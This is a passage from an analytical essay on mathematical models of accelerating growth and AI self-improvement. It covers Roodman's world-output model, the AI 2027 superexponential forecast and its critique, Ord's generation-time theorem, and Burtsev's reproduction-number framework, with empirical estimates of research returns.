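David Roodman repeated the exercise with gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He thought output was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. Output also avoids the problem that made von Foerster's forecast fail, because it kept growing strongly after population growth slowed.

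Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation to represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, which a smooth curve leaves out. He hoped that this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain in the fitted model. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never explodes.

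A probability as small as 1 in 10⁶⁹ is a reason to doubt the model. It reflects random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters but, as Roodman notes, not uncertainty about the model's structure. Even a 1% chance that growth follows some other law would far outweigh it.

The model's record on timing is also poor. When Roodman started it in 10,000 BCE, the median explosion came in 1527. One simulated history exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not exploded by 5000 CE. He also fitted the model only to data before a given date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. All four data points since 1990 were lower than forecast. A colleague of his observes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that growth has not sped up since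 1880, yet the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043.

Roodman concludes that the infinity is impossible but that the acceleration deserves attention. He says neglected factors could take over before the infinity, including the time new inventions take to spread and natural resources. When he added to his model a stock of resources that the economy uses up, output accelerated much as before and then collapsed. The broad pattern of past growth alone therefore can't show whether an explosion, a collapse or a slowdown will follow.

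He also argues that the model is more than a fitted curve because it follows from standard economic theory once investment can improve technology as well as buy machines. That is a better reason to take the acceleration seriously than the close fit. But von Foerster also had a mechanism, and it stopped working within a decade of his paper.

### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying forecast estimated when AIs might become "superhuman coders", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons, using the stricter version in which a model must succeed at 80% of tasks. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability each to exponential growth and to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling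 takes 10% less time than the one before.

The horizon started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months. The second then takes 4.05 months, the third 3.6, and so on. The time taken by the first n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. In general the infinity comes at the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. With a first doubling of 4 months it would come after 40. Written as a function of time in months, the horizon is

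H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is the growth equation with p = 1.15. The horizon is about 2 hours after one year, 38 hours after two years, 9,900 hours after three years and 14 million hours after three and a half years.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that the date of the infinity doesn't depend on the starting level. Titotal wrote that, with the same two timing numbers, a model with a horizon of one nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the job required a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user had already tried something similar with the project's own code, and the most common arrival date in simulations starting from 15 nanoseconds was still the middle of 2026.

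The nanosecond test is slightly unfair because the forecasters estimated the 4.5 months for models with a horizon of about 15 minutes. If the speed of doubling depends on the horizon, a model with a 15-nanosecond horizon is 36 doublings further back, so its first doubling should take about 16 years and the infinity should be 163 years away. But the test still shows that the date depends on just two numbers, and the forecasters gave one of them, the 10%, no uncertainty.

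The forecasters used the curve only until the horizon passed a threshold, then switched to another method. Eli Lifland set his threshold at 10 years of human work and his co-author Nikola set his at 1.5 months. The curve's approach to infinity still affects the forecast, because it makes the choice of threshold matter much less. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, the curve reaches 1.5 months of work after 29 months and 10 years of work after 37. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take 45 and 73 months. The 80-fold disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be therefore moves the date by eight months instead of 28.

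None of this acceleration comes from RSI. The forecasters modelled AI's help with research separately and applied it to every curve, including the one they called exponential. The 10% therefore needed its own justification, and titotal found the arguments for it weak. One argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. On the curve, the later step takes about 40% less time. Titotal replied that today's models rely on large numbers of training examples, and that examples of long projects are much scarcer than those of short ones.

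Another argument was that an AI better than any human should have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually reach infinity. The forecasters were unsure about this, because METR scores models on absolute success, and a success rate that keeps falling as tasks get longer will eventually drop below the threshold. If the argument held, it would describe a coordinate singularity. It would show that the horizon becomes infinite at some level of ability, but not that this happens after ten times the first doubling time.

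titotal's critique fits two super-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Each has three adjustable parameters and they fit about equally well, but one has an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. Ord gives a simpler example. If monthly growth rates continue the pattern 10%, 20%, 30%, the quantity follows e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, even though the rising rates look like the approach to a singularity.

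Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before its publication and accepted several points. He agreed to drop an argument about delays between training and release, which titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion if it was valid at all. He also agreed that a widely shared graph, which his colleagues had presented as the scenario's prediction, did not represent the model. His revised model, released that June, included uncertainty in the 10% figure. In titotal's view, it fixed some problems but left most of the objections unresolved. Lifland still thought super-exponential growth plausible, and he defended publishing a flawed model because doing so makes the forecasters' reasoning visible and gives others something to improve. The exchange supports his point about visibility, since titotal worked out the infinity from the forecasters' published description of the curve.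 Another modeller, in *The practical value of flawed models*, had already set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero when running the simulation.

Later data have not settled which curve is right. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, reports that the doubling time fell from about 7 months before 2024 to about 3.5 months since. A curve whose doubling time shrinks steadily would produce such a fall, but so would a single switch from one exponential to a faster one, and the post favours the second explanation. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, and the post predicts that the boost from this spending will fade once it can no longer grow so quickly.

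The two explanations predict different trends after the switch. On the AI 2027 curve, the doubling time should fall by about a third over four successive doublings, whereas on a faster exponential it should stay the same. METR estimated a doubling time of 4 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and 3 months for those released in 2025 alone. The decrease is in the direction the AI 2027 curve predicts, but both estimates include the 2025 models, and a few unusual models could have caused such a small gap.

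## How the length of each round limits growth

The equation dA/dt = kA^p treats self-improvement as continuous, so any rise in A immediately speeds up the research that raises A further. In a real loop, an improvement does not speed up research until the round is over and the successor is doing the research.

This simplification does little harm when p is 1, but it can create an infinity when p is above 1. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, but gains feed back only at the end of each round. The table gives the value of A after one year.

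| Rounds in the year | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 30 |
| Continuous | 2.72 | infinite |

The p = 1 column works like compound interest at 100% a year. A saver earns more from monthly compounding than from yearly, but almost nothing extra from compounding more often than daily. At p = 2, more frequent compounding keeps increasing A, but A becomes infinite only if the gains compound infinitely many times within the year. The continuous equation assumes that they do, though it has no symbol for the length of a round.

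### Ord's theorem

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces the continuous equation with numbered rounds. If Aₙ is capability after n rounds and f(Aₙ) is the gain from the next one, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, but every value is finite. This would still be true with a faster-growing f, because only finitely many rounds come before any given round and each adds a finite amount.

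The generation time, Tₙ, is how long the nth round takes. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In a reactor, a few delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation enough for operators to control the reaction. Round n ends at time T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, and capability then stays level until the next round ends, so its graph is a staircase. The staircase can get steeper because each round adds more capability or because each round takes less time. Ord proves that only shortening the rounds can produce a singularity.

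Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher known for paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Second, the gains must add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, capability cannot exceed its starting value plus that total, however many rounds take place. Capability can therefore become infinite in finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

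If both hold, capability passes every level, however high, before the total time t∞ has elapsed. The gains have no upper limit, so for any given level, some round takes capability past it. That round ends before t∞ because the rounds after it also take some time.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't compensate for failing the other. Ord shows this with two examples. In the figures below, both start at A = 1 and have a first round of one year.

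In one model, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, which it reaches after 2.1 years. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. Infinitely many rounds would therefore take forever, so A never becomes infinite.

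In the other case, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 years, but their gains add up without limit, so A becomes infinite after 100.6 years. One year before then, the loop has completed about 10²⁰⁰ rounds, and A has risen by only 461. No real system could complete so many rounds, so this singularity is unphysical.

Ord argues that a tiny difference in how fast the rounds get shorter matters more than a vast difference in what each round achieves. That is true for whether A ever reaches infinity, but it would be a poor way to judge danger. The loop with no singularity exceeds every physical limit in about two years, while the loop with one looks harmless for a century. Ord acknowledges that classifying loops by their behaviour at infinity may not carry over to a world with finite limits.

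### Doubling time is a different quantity

A falling doubling time can look like the approach to a singularity even when the generation time is constant. Suppose each round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time is three months in the first round, six weeks in the second, three weeks in the third and about 11 days in the fourth. After a year, A has risen 32,768-fold. But the loop still completes only four rounds a year, so A is finite at every date.

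Ord defines a round's doubling time as its generation time divided by the number of doublings it produces. A loop that doubles A every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples A every two seconds. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero indicates super-exponential growth, but whether a singularity is possible depends on the generation time. METR's estimated doubling times for its time horizon therefore cannot show whether a singularity is possible, however quickly they fall.

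### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

In the earliest of these models, the rounds get shorter. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once AI systems did the research that makes computers cheaper. The cost of computing was halving about every four years. He reasoned that the halving time would fall to two years when the artificial research community became as large as the human one, and would keep falling as the artificial community grew.

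Ord turns this into a series. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, AI researchers running on the new machines think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, then the next in six months. The total time is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which sums to four years. At the end of each round, speed lies on the curve 4/(4 − t), with t in years, which satisfies the growth equation with p = 2.

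Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips.

| Year | Speed, no floor | Speed, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the floor, speed doubles every three months from year 3.5 onwards, so it grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. Any floor prevents speed from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it doesn't guarantee that growth will be manageable. The growth rate depends on how long the shortest round is. Speed would grow fourfold each year with six-month rounds and 4,096-fold with one-month rounds.

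Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on the length of a round, because each kind of improvement seems to need a certain minimum time. AI might speed up its own training, for example, but he expects training times to stop falling eventually. This is an engineering judgement, and he does not estimate the floor. He also doubts that each doubling of chip speed would need the same amount of research, since past doublings have needed more and more labour and capital.

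Solomonoff used continuous equations, in which money spent on computers adds to the research community immediately. The equations reach infinity between 4.6 and 21.5 years after the starting point, depending on how much people spend. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations stop being valid as the infinity approaches. He treated his own infinity only as a sign that the research community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

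### Moravec's refinement

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result. He assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a constant number of humans add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed follows the growth equation with p = 2 and becomes infinite in finite time.

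Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, extended this to exponents between 1 and 2 and admitted he was surprised that an exponent of 2 had been enough to produce a singularity. As in the general growth equation, the singularity comes later as the exponent approaches 1.

According to Ord, Moravec also found that speed does not have to double with each generation of machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the original time, which adds up to 1.64. With an initial round of two years, speed would become infinite after 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds shrink as 1/n and there is no singularity. The borderline lies just above n log n, or more exactly just above n log n log log n and so on. The same kind of borderline separates A log A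 from A(log A)² in the continuous equation, but this one applies to how quickly the rounds shorten.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and thought a mathematical singularity unlikely. Ord quotes his objection that it is hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Kurzweil preferred A log A for that reason.

### A speed limit set by delay

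Ord's theorem rules out a singularity if rounds have a minimum length, but it does not limit how fast a loop can amplify when its rounds stay the same length. Burtsev (2026) derives such a limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He measures capability by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. He asks what happens to a small gain on this scale beyond AI's expected course, such as one from an unexpected discovery.

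The answer depends on the reproduction number R, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When R is above 1, the extra gain grows at a rate λ that satisfies

1 + λ/(vσ) = R e^(−λτ)

Here v is the pace of progress, σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises, and τ is the delay before an improvement returns as better research. If λ is positive, the left side is greater than 1, so e^(λτ) must be less than R. It follows that

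λ < ln(R)/τ

Doing more research each month raises v, which brings λ closer to this limit but never past it. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the limit is 0.81 a year, so an extra gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. If vσ is 1 per year, λ is 0.29 a year. Increasing v tenfold raises λ to 0.68, and another tenfold increase raises it to 0.80. Halving the delay would double the limit to 1.62.

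The limit applies to the extra gain, not to total capability, which can also rise for reasons unrelated to feedback. Burtsev's scale is logarithmic, so a gain that grows exponentially on it grows super-exponentially in terms of cost. His result is therefore compatible with super-exponential growth as long as R stays above 1. Ord likewise finds that equations in which today's speed of progress depends on capability a fixed time ago allow super-exponential growth but no singularity.

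Burtsev assumed values for the delay, τ, without measuring it. He used six months in his main scenarios, about three and a half months for closed laboratories with fast internal cycles, and a year for rival blocs that have to replicate each other's advances. With R = 1.5, those delays give limits of 0.81, 1.35 and 0.41 a year, so uncertainty about τ alone changes the limit more than threefold.

### Real loops and their lengths

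The length of a round depends on which part of its own development AI is improving. Ord gives lengths ranging from seconds to decades. An agent can redesign its harness in seconds, though testing whether the new harness is better may add minutes or hours. A better method for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months to produce a better model. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* likewise predicts the shortest lags in software, where a round requires training a new model, and the longest in chip production, where it requires building new factories.

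All these loops can run at once, so improvements may arrive almost continuously, but that doesn't make the continuous equation accurate. Suppose 52 teams each work on year-long projects and start one week apart. After the first year, an improvement arrives every week. But the one that arrives in week 52 can help only with projects that start after it, and those take another year to finish. Staggering the projects makes progress smoother without shortening the time it takes for one improvement to help produce the next. Even when the loops differ in length, the number of successive improvements that can build on one another in any period is at most the number of times the shortest loop fits into that period.

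That argument rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but if the shortest loop takes a minute, it still allows about half a million rounds a year. How much growth is possible then depends on how much a short loop can achieve without the longer ones. Ord doubts that a harness loop could take off alone, and an agent that has found the best harness for its model would indeed have to wait for a better model to improve further.

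The limit of Burtsev's equation for very fast research can make this more precise. With two loops in one organisation, each with its own reproduction number and delay, the condition becomes

R₁e^(−λτ₁) + R₂e^(−λτ₂) = 1

Suppose a one-month loop has a reproduction number of 0.5 and a one-year loop has one of 1. The long loop alone would keep an extra gain constant, but together the loops amplify it at a rate of 0.64 a year. Making the short loop instantaneous would raise that rate only to 0.69, because each gain from the short loop produces another only half its size, so further growth soon depends on the long loop, which still takes a year.

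If the short loop had a reproduction number of 1.1 instead, it could by itself make gains grow at a rate of 1.14 a year. Cutting its delay from a month to a day would raise that rate to about 35 a year. The objection about many loops therefore holds if some short loop can sustain itself, but not if every short loop depends on a long one for fresh gains. An agent that keeps finding larger improvements to its harness, with no change to the model inside, would be evidence that a short loop can sustain itself.

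Short loops can also help by speeding up the long ones. A better harness might let agents design the next training run in a day instead of a month. But if the run takes three months, the round shrinks only from four months to just over three, and further improvements to the harness barely shorten the round.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines these limits into a sequence of four phases. He assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, which he finds plausible. (If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would settle into a straight line once the generation time stopped falling.)

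At first, humans do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine timescales and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

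The Solomonoff example with the three-month floor goes through the middle two phases. If humans alone doubled computing speed every two years, it would grow by 41% a year. In the example, growth accelerates as the rounds shrink from two years to three months, then settles at 1,500% a year. Acceleration ends when speed has risen eightfold, because the first round is eight times as long as the shortest possible one.

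The ceiling on speed determines how long the machine-speed phase lasts. If the ceiling is around 1,000 times the starting speed, the phase lasts less than two years, and a ceiling 1,000 times higher adds only two and a half years. If the ceiling is six times the starting speed, progress stops before the rounds reach their minimum length, so the machine-speed phase never happens.

The second phase would be the hardest to interpret while it was happening. Up to year 3.75, the loop with a floor has exactly the same speeds as the loop that becomes infinite in year 4. The curve 4/(4 − t) would fit every point, so a forecaster with perfect data could use it and wrongly predict infinite speed three months later. In practice there might be some warning, since Ord expects the growth rate to rise more slowly towards the end of this phase.

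He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows. In the Solomonoff example, such a report would not have revealed the floor by year 3.75 either, because the length of each round had halved every time until then. But an engineer who knew the factory needed three months to make the chips could have predicted the floor from the start.

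## When research gains outrun rising difficulty

Each improvement to an AI makes it a better researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so those that remain take more work. A self-improvement loop amplifies gains only if the first effect is larger than the second. The length of a round limits how fast the loop can amplify a gain, but it doesn't determine whether the gain grows or fades.

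### The reproduction number

Burtsev makes this comparison with three quantities, all of which refer to x, his logarithmic measure of capability. Each 1% improvement in efficiency raises x by about 0.01.

The recursive gain, a, is the percentage by which research could become more productive for each 1% improvement in the AI. The operational closure, χ, is the share of that benefit that survives the development process and reaches the next model. Code that fails review lowers χ, and so does an experiment that nobody has the chips to run. The hardness, σ, is the percentage by which progress slows for each 1% improvement because further discoveries are harder to make. The reproduction number is

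R = χa/σ

Suppose a is 0.8, χ is 0.75 and σ is 0.5. A 1% improvement then raises research productivity by 0.6%, while rising difficulty lowers it by 0.5%, so research goes 0.1% faster. R is 1.2, and the loop is supercritical, meaning that gains amplify. If slow reviews cut χ to 0.5, the same improvement raises productivity by only 0.4%, and research goes 0.1% slower. R is then 0.8, and the loop is subcritical.

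As the example suggests, R is a property of the whole organisation, not just the model. High closure doesn't require full autonomy. A company where people efficiently check and adopt the AI's work can have a higher χ than one where an autonomous system produces changes that mostly fail their tests.

The same threshold is already present in the growth equation. When AI supplies all the research labour and compute is fixed, Jones's equation for technological progress becomes dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β), where A is computational efficiency, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find. Writing x = log A and dividing both sides by A gives

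dx/dt = δC^λ × e^(λx) × e^(−βx)

The first exponential is the feedback, so λ is the gain that survives the pipeline. The second is the rising difficulty, so β is the hardness. Therefore R = λ/β, and the growth exponent is

p = 1 + λ − β = 1 + β(R − 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 exactly when R is above 1. The earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 has p = 1.2 and R = 1.5. If each improvement takes a fixed time to go round the loop, growth with R above 1 no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but extra gains still grow.

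An advantage of measuring R rather than p is that R stays the same if we track the square root of A instead of A. In the earlier example, that change raised p from 1.2 to 1.4, but R would still be 1.5 because the gain and the hardness both double. However, R is less useful for predicting timing. With λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, R is also 1.5, but p is only 1.02. In the earlier calculation, lowering p to 1.02 moved the blow-up from 7 years away to 71.

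### Fast progress without amplification

In Burtsev's model, the pace of progress multiplies both the feedback and the hardening, so it cancels out of R. Progress can therefore be slow when R is above 1, and it can be fast when R is below 1 if a company adds researchers and chips.

Two hypothetical companies both have a hardness of 0.5, and their improvements feed back without delay. The first has an R of 0.8 and cuts the cost of its tasks tenfold every year because it keeps adding staff and hardware. The second has an R of 1.2 and cuts the cost of its tasks by 10% a year. If a lucky discovery puts each company slightly ahead of its expected course, the first company's lead over that course halves every three years, while the second's doubles every 66 years.

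Only the slow company has a runaway loop, though nobody there would notice it, and the fast company could transform the world without one. A graph of benchmark scores therefore can't show which side of the threshold a company is on. Burtsev argues that a researcher would have to estimate the gain and the hardness over several development cycles and check whether each increase in ability is getting better at producing the next.

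### A runaway that ends by itself

In Jones's equation, the hardness β stays constant as research advances. Burtsev instead lets it rise as a research approach nears its limit, using a hardness of 2/(1 − x), where x is 0 at today's capability and 1 at the most the current approach can deliver. The hardness is 2 today, 4 halfway to the limit and 20 nine tenths of the way there.

Suppose the gain is 4 and all of it survives the pipeline. Then R = 4(1 − x)/2 = 2(1 − x), which is above 1 only while x is below 0.5. The table shows R and the speed of research relative to its starting speed, assuming gains feed back immediately.

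| x | R | Speed | Speed without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Research speeds up until x = 0.5 and then slows down, even though nobody has intervened and no resource has run out. The feedback still matters after the runaway ends. At x = 0.8, research has slowed to about its starting speed, but it is still 25 times as fast as it would be without feedback.

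A breakthrough could restart the process. If a new type of model moved the limit from 1 to 1.5 when x was 0.5, the hardness would drop from 4 to 2 and R would rise from 1 back to 2. Burtsev therefore expects that progress could include several runaways, each ending when researchers exhaust an approach.

He also simulated how long it would take to reach two thresholds, which he labels artificial general intelligence (x = 0.5) and artificial superintelligence (x = 0.8). He set the pace so that, without feedback, the first would arrive in 2050, which is close to the median in recent expert surveys. In these runs χ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves, and gains take six months to feed back.

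| Gain a | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Crossing R = 1 causes no abrupt change. Even when R stays well below 1, feedback makes the second date 22 years earlier. With a gain of 3, R barely exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before x = 0.5, but the second date comes 71 years earlier. A policy that treated R below 1 as safe and R above 1 as dangerous would therefore draw an arbitrary line. The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour and acknowledges that no direct estimates exist for either the gain or the hardness.

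### Two laboratories below the threshold

Companies also learn from each other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and that any gain at one also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. If one makes a discovery worth 1 unit, it gains 0.7 in the next round and its rival gains 0.4, a total of 1.1. In the round after that, they gain 0.65 and 0.56, a total of 1.21. Together they have an R of 1.1, which is enough to sustain a runaway that neither could sustain alone.

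In Burtsev's general version, the numbers form a table with a row and a column for each laboratory:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The R of the whole system is the largest eigenvalue of this table, the factor by which gains multiply each round once their split between the laboratories is stable. Here it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. With more laboratories the calculation is longer, but the threshold is still 1.

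Transfers raise the largest eigenvalue only if gains flow in both directions. If A learned nothing from B, the eigenvalue would stay at 0.7 however much B copied from A, because no gain would return to A. With transfers of 0.9 one way and 0.2 the other, it would be 1.12. A company could therefore correctly report an R of 0.7 and still mislead regulators about the industry. Regulators would also need to know how much the company learns from its competitors and how much they learn from it.

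Burtsev compares secretive laboratories, the strongest of which starts with an R of exactly 1, with an open group whose members are all below 1 but share a lot. The open group puts in 20% less research effort and takes longer over each round, but it still gets from the first threshold to the second in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the secretive laboratories. Because he made up the numbers for both groups, the comparison shows only that sharing can outweigh effort.

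### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that feedback could outrun rising difficulty for long. He argues that the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. One of his reasons for doubting those assumptions is diminishing returns.

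Thorstad's targets include Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, who calls the difficulty of improving a system its recalcitrance. According to *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom inferred from past progress in hardware and software that the intelligence of AI systems has doubled every 18 months, which would mean that recalcitrance falls as they become more powerful. Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware over the last fifty years. Each improvement in hardware has produced a smaller gain in intelligence than the one before, so recalcitrance seems to have risen.

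The growth equation gives very different results depending on which side of this disagreement is right. If recalcitrance halves whenever A doubles, and the amount of research AI does is proportional to A, then p is 2 and A reaches infinity in finite time. If recalcitrance rises with A at all, β is above 1. Since λ is at most 1, R is then below 1 and gains fade.

This conclusion follows only if A is efficiency, but Thorstad's evidence is about intelligence. In the data that *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used for the chess program Stockfish, each doubling of computing speed adds about 99 Elo points, so each further 99 points takes twice as much computing power as the last. We can't infer R from these apparent steeply diminishing returns, because the computing power needed for an Elo point doesn't determine either of the quantities R compares, which are how much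 extra research a gain in efficiency would make possible and how much harder the next gain is.

The main reply to objections of this kind comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Every equation with a positive β already includes diminishing returns, and some still blow up because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion, but Thorstad can make the weaker claim that its defenders still need to give a positive reason to think λ exceeds β.

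His doubts about speed and size would also remain if R were proven to be above 1. In the example with a gain of 4, R starts at 2, but research never reaches twice its starting speed. R would have to stay above 1 over a large range of capability to produce the growth he is arguing against.

### Estimates from past research

The positive reason would have to be an estimate of λ/β. If research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation requires β times the growth rate of efficiency to equal λ times the growth rate of effort, so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. This method needs only those two growth rates, but it fails when growth is not yet steady.

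The best-known estimate, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, covers the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives 0.27, though Bloom and his colleagues calculated 0.32. At 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. They concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

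Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller model, which allows for random variation, to the same data and got 0.25. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, so the 67 years of data provide only about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would. They could not even rule out that research effort, as Bloom's team measured it, had no effect on productivity. If we assume that it had some effect, the estimate of 0.25 is well below 1, with a standard error of 0.06. But the US economy is a poor guide to AI software, where ideas may run out at a quite different rate.

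The chess engine Stockfish is closer to the subject, and the data on it are better. Volunteers improve the program continually and publish its playing strength and the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of strength from 2013 to 2024, converted them into savings in computing power, and treated the daily tests as research effort. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a ratio of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1, so chess research looks slightly subcritical but could be on either side of the threshold.

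Stockfish also shows that the shortcut can fail badly. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an estimate of 2.4, almost three times that of the full model. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that automated chess research was bound to explode.

For each of four other kinds of software, the team had one figure for the average rate of progress. They began with a very broad range of possible values for λ/β, 90% of them between 0.03 and 37.5, and used that figure to narrow the range. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published on the subject.

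| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | λ/β (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the intervals include values well below it. The exception is SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Their interval lies wholly above 1, but their data is the weakest of the four. The team inferred the two-year doubling time, which nobody had measured, from a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

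Another weakness is that the estimate of λ/β depends on which authors are counted. When a field is young, a narrow count, such as people working on the leading programs, usually grows faster than a broad one, and faster growth in effort means a lower λ/β. The researchers had too little data to test which count was right. They also left out computing power, which grew over the same periods and may explain some of the progress.

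Two of the rows measure the wrong kind of efficiency. An explosion in the number of AI researchers requires programs that need less computing power to run, but the computer vision figures measure the computing power needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how many examples a program needs in order to learn.

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI, the research organisation where the three researchers worked, puts most weight on chess because the data are best there. It calls the chess result weak evidence against an explosion and doesn't consider the estimates as a whole strong evidence for one. Eth and Davidson's more optimistic argument draws heavily on Epoch's estimates, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

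### An estimate for AI companies today

All these figures assume that AI does all the research. At present it does only part of it, so a given improvement in efficiency increases research effort by less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how strong the loop is now.

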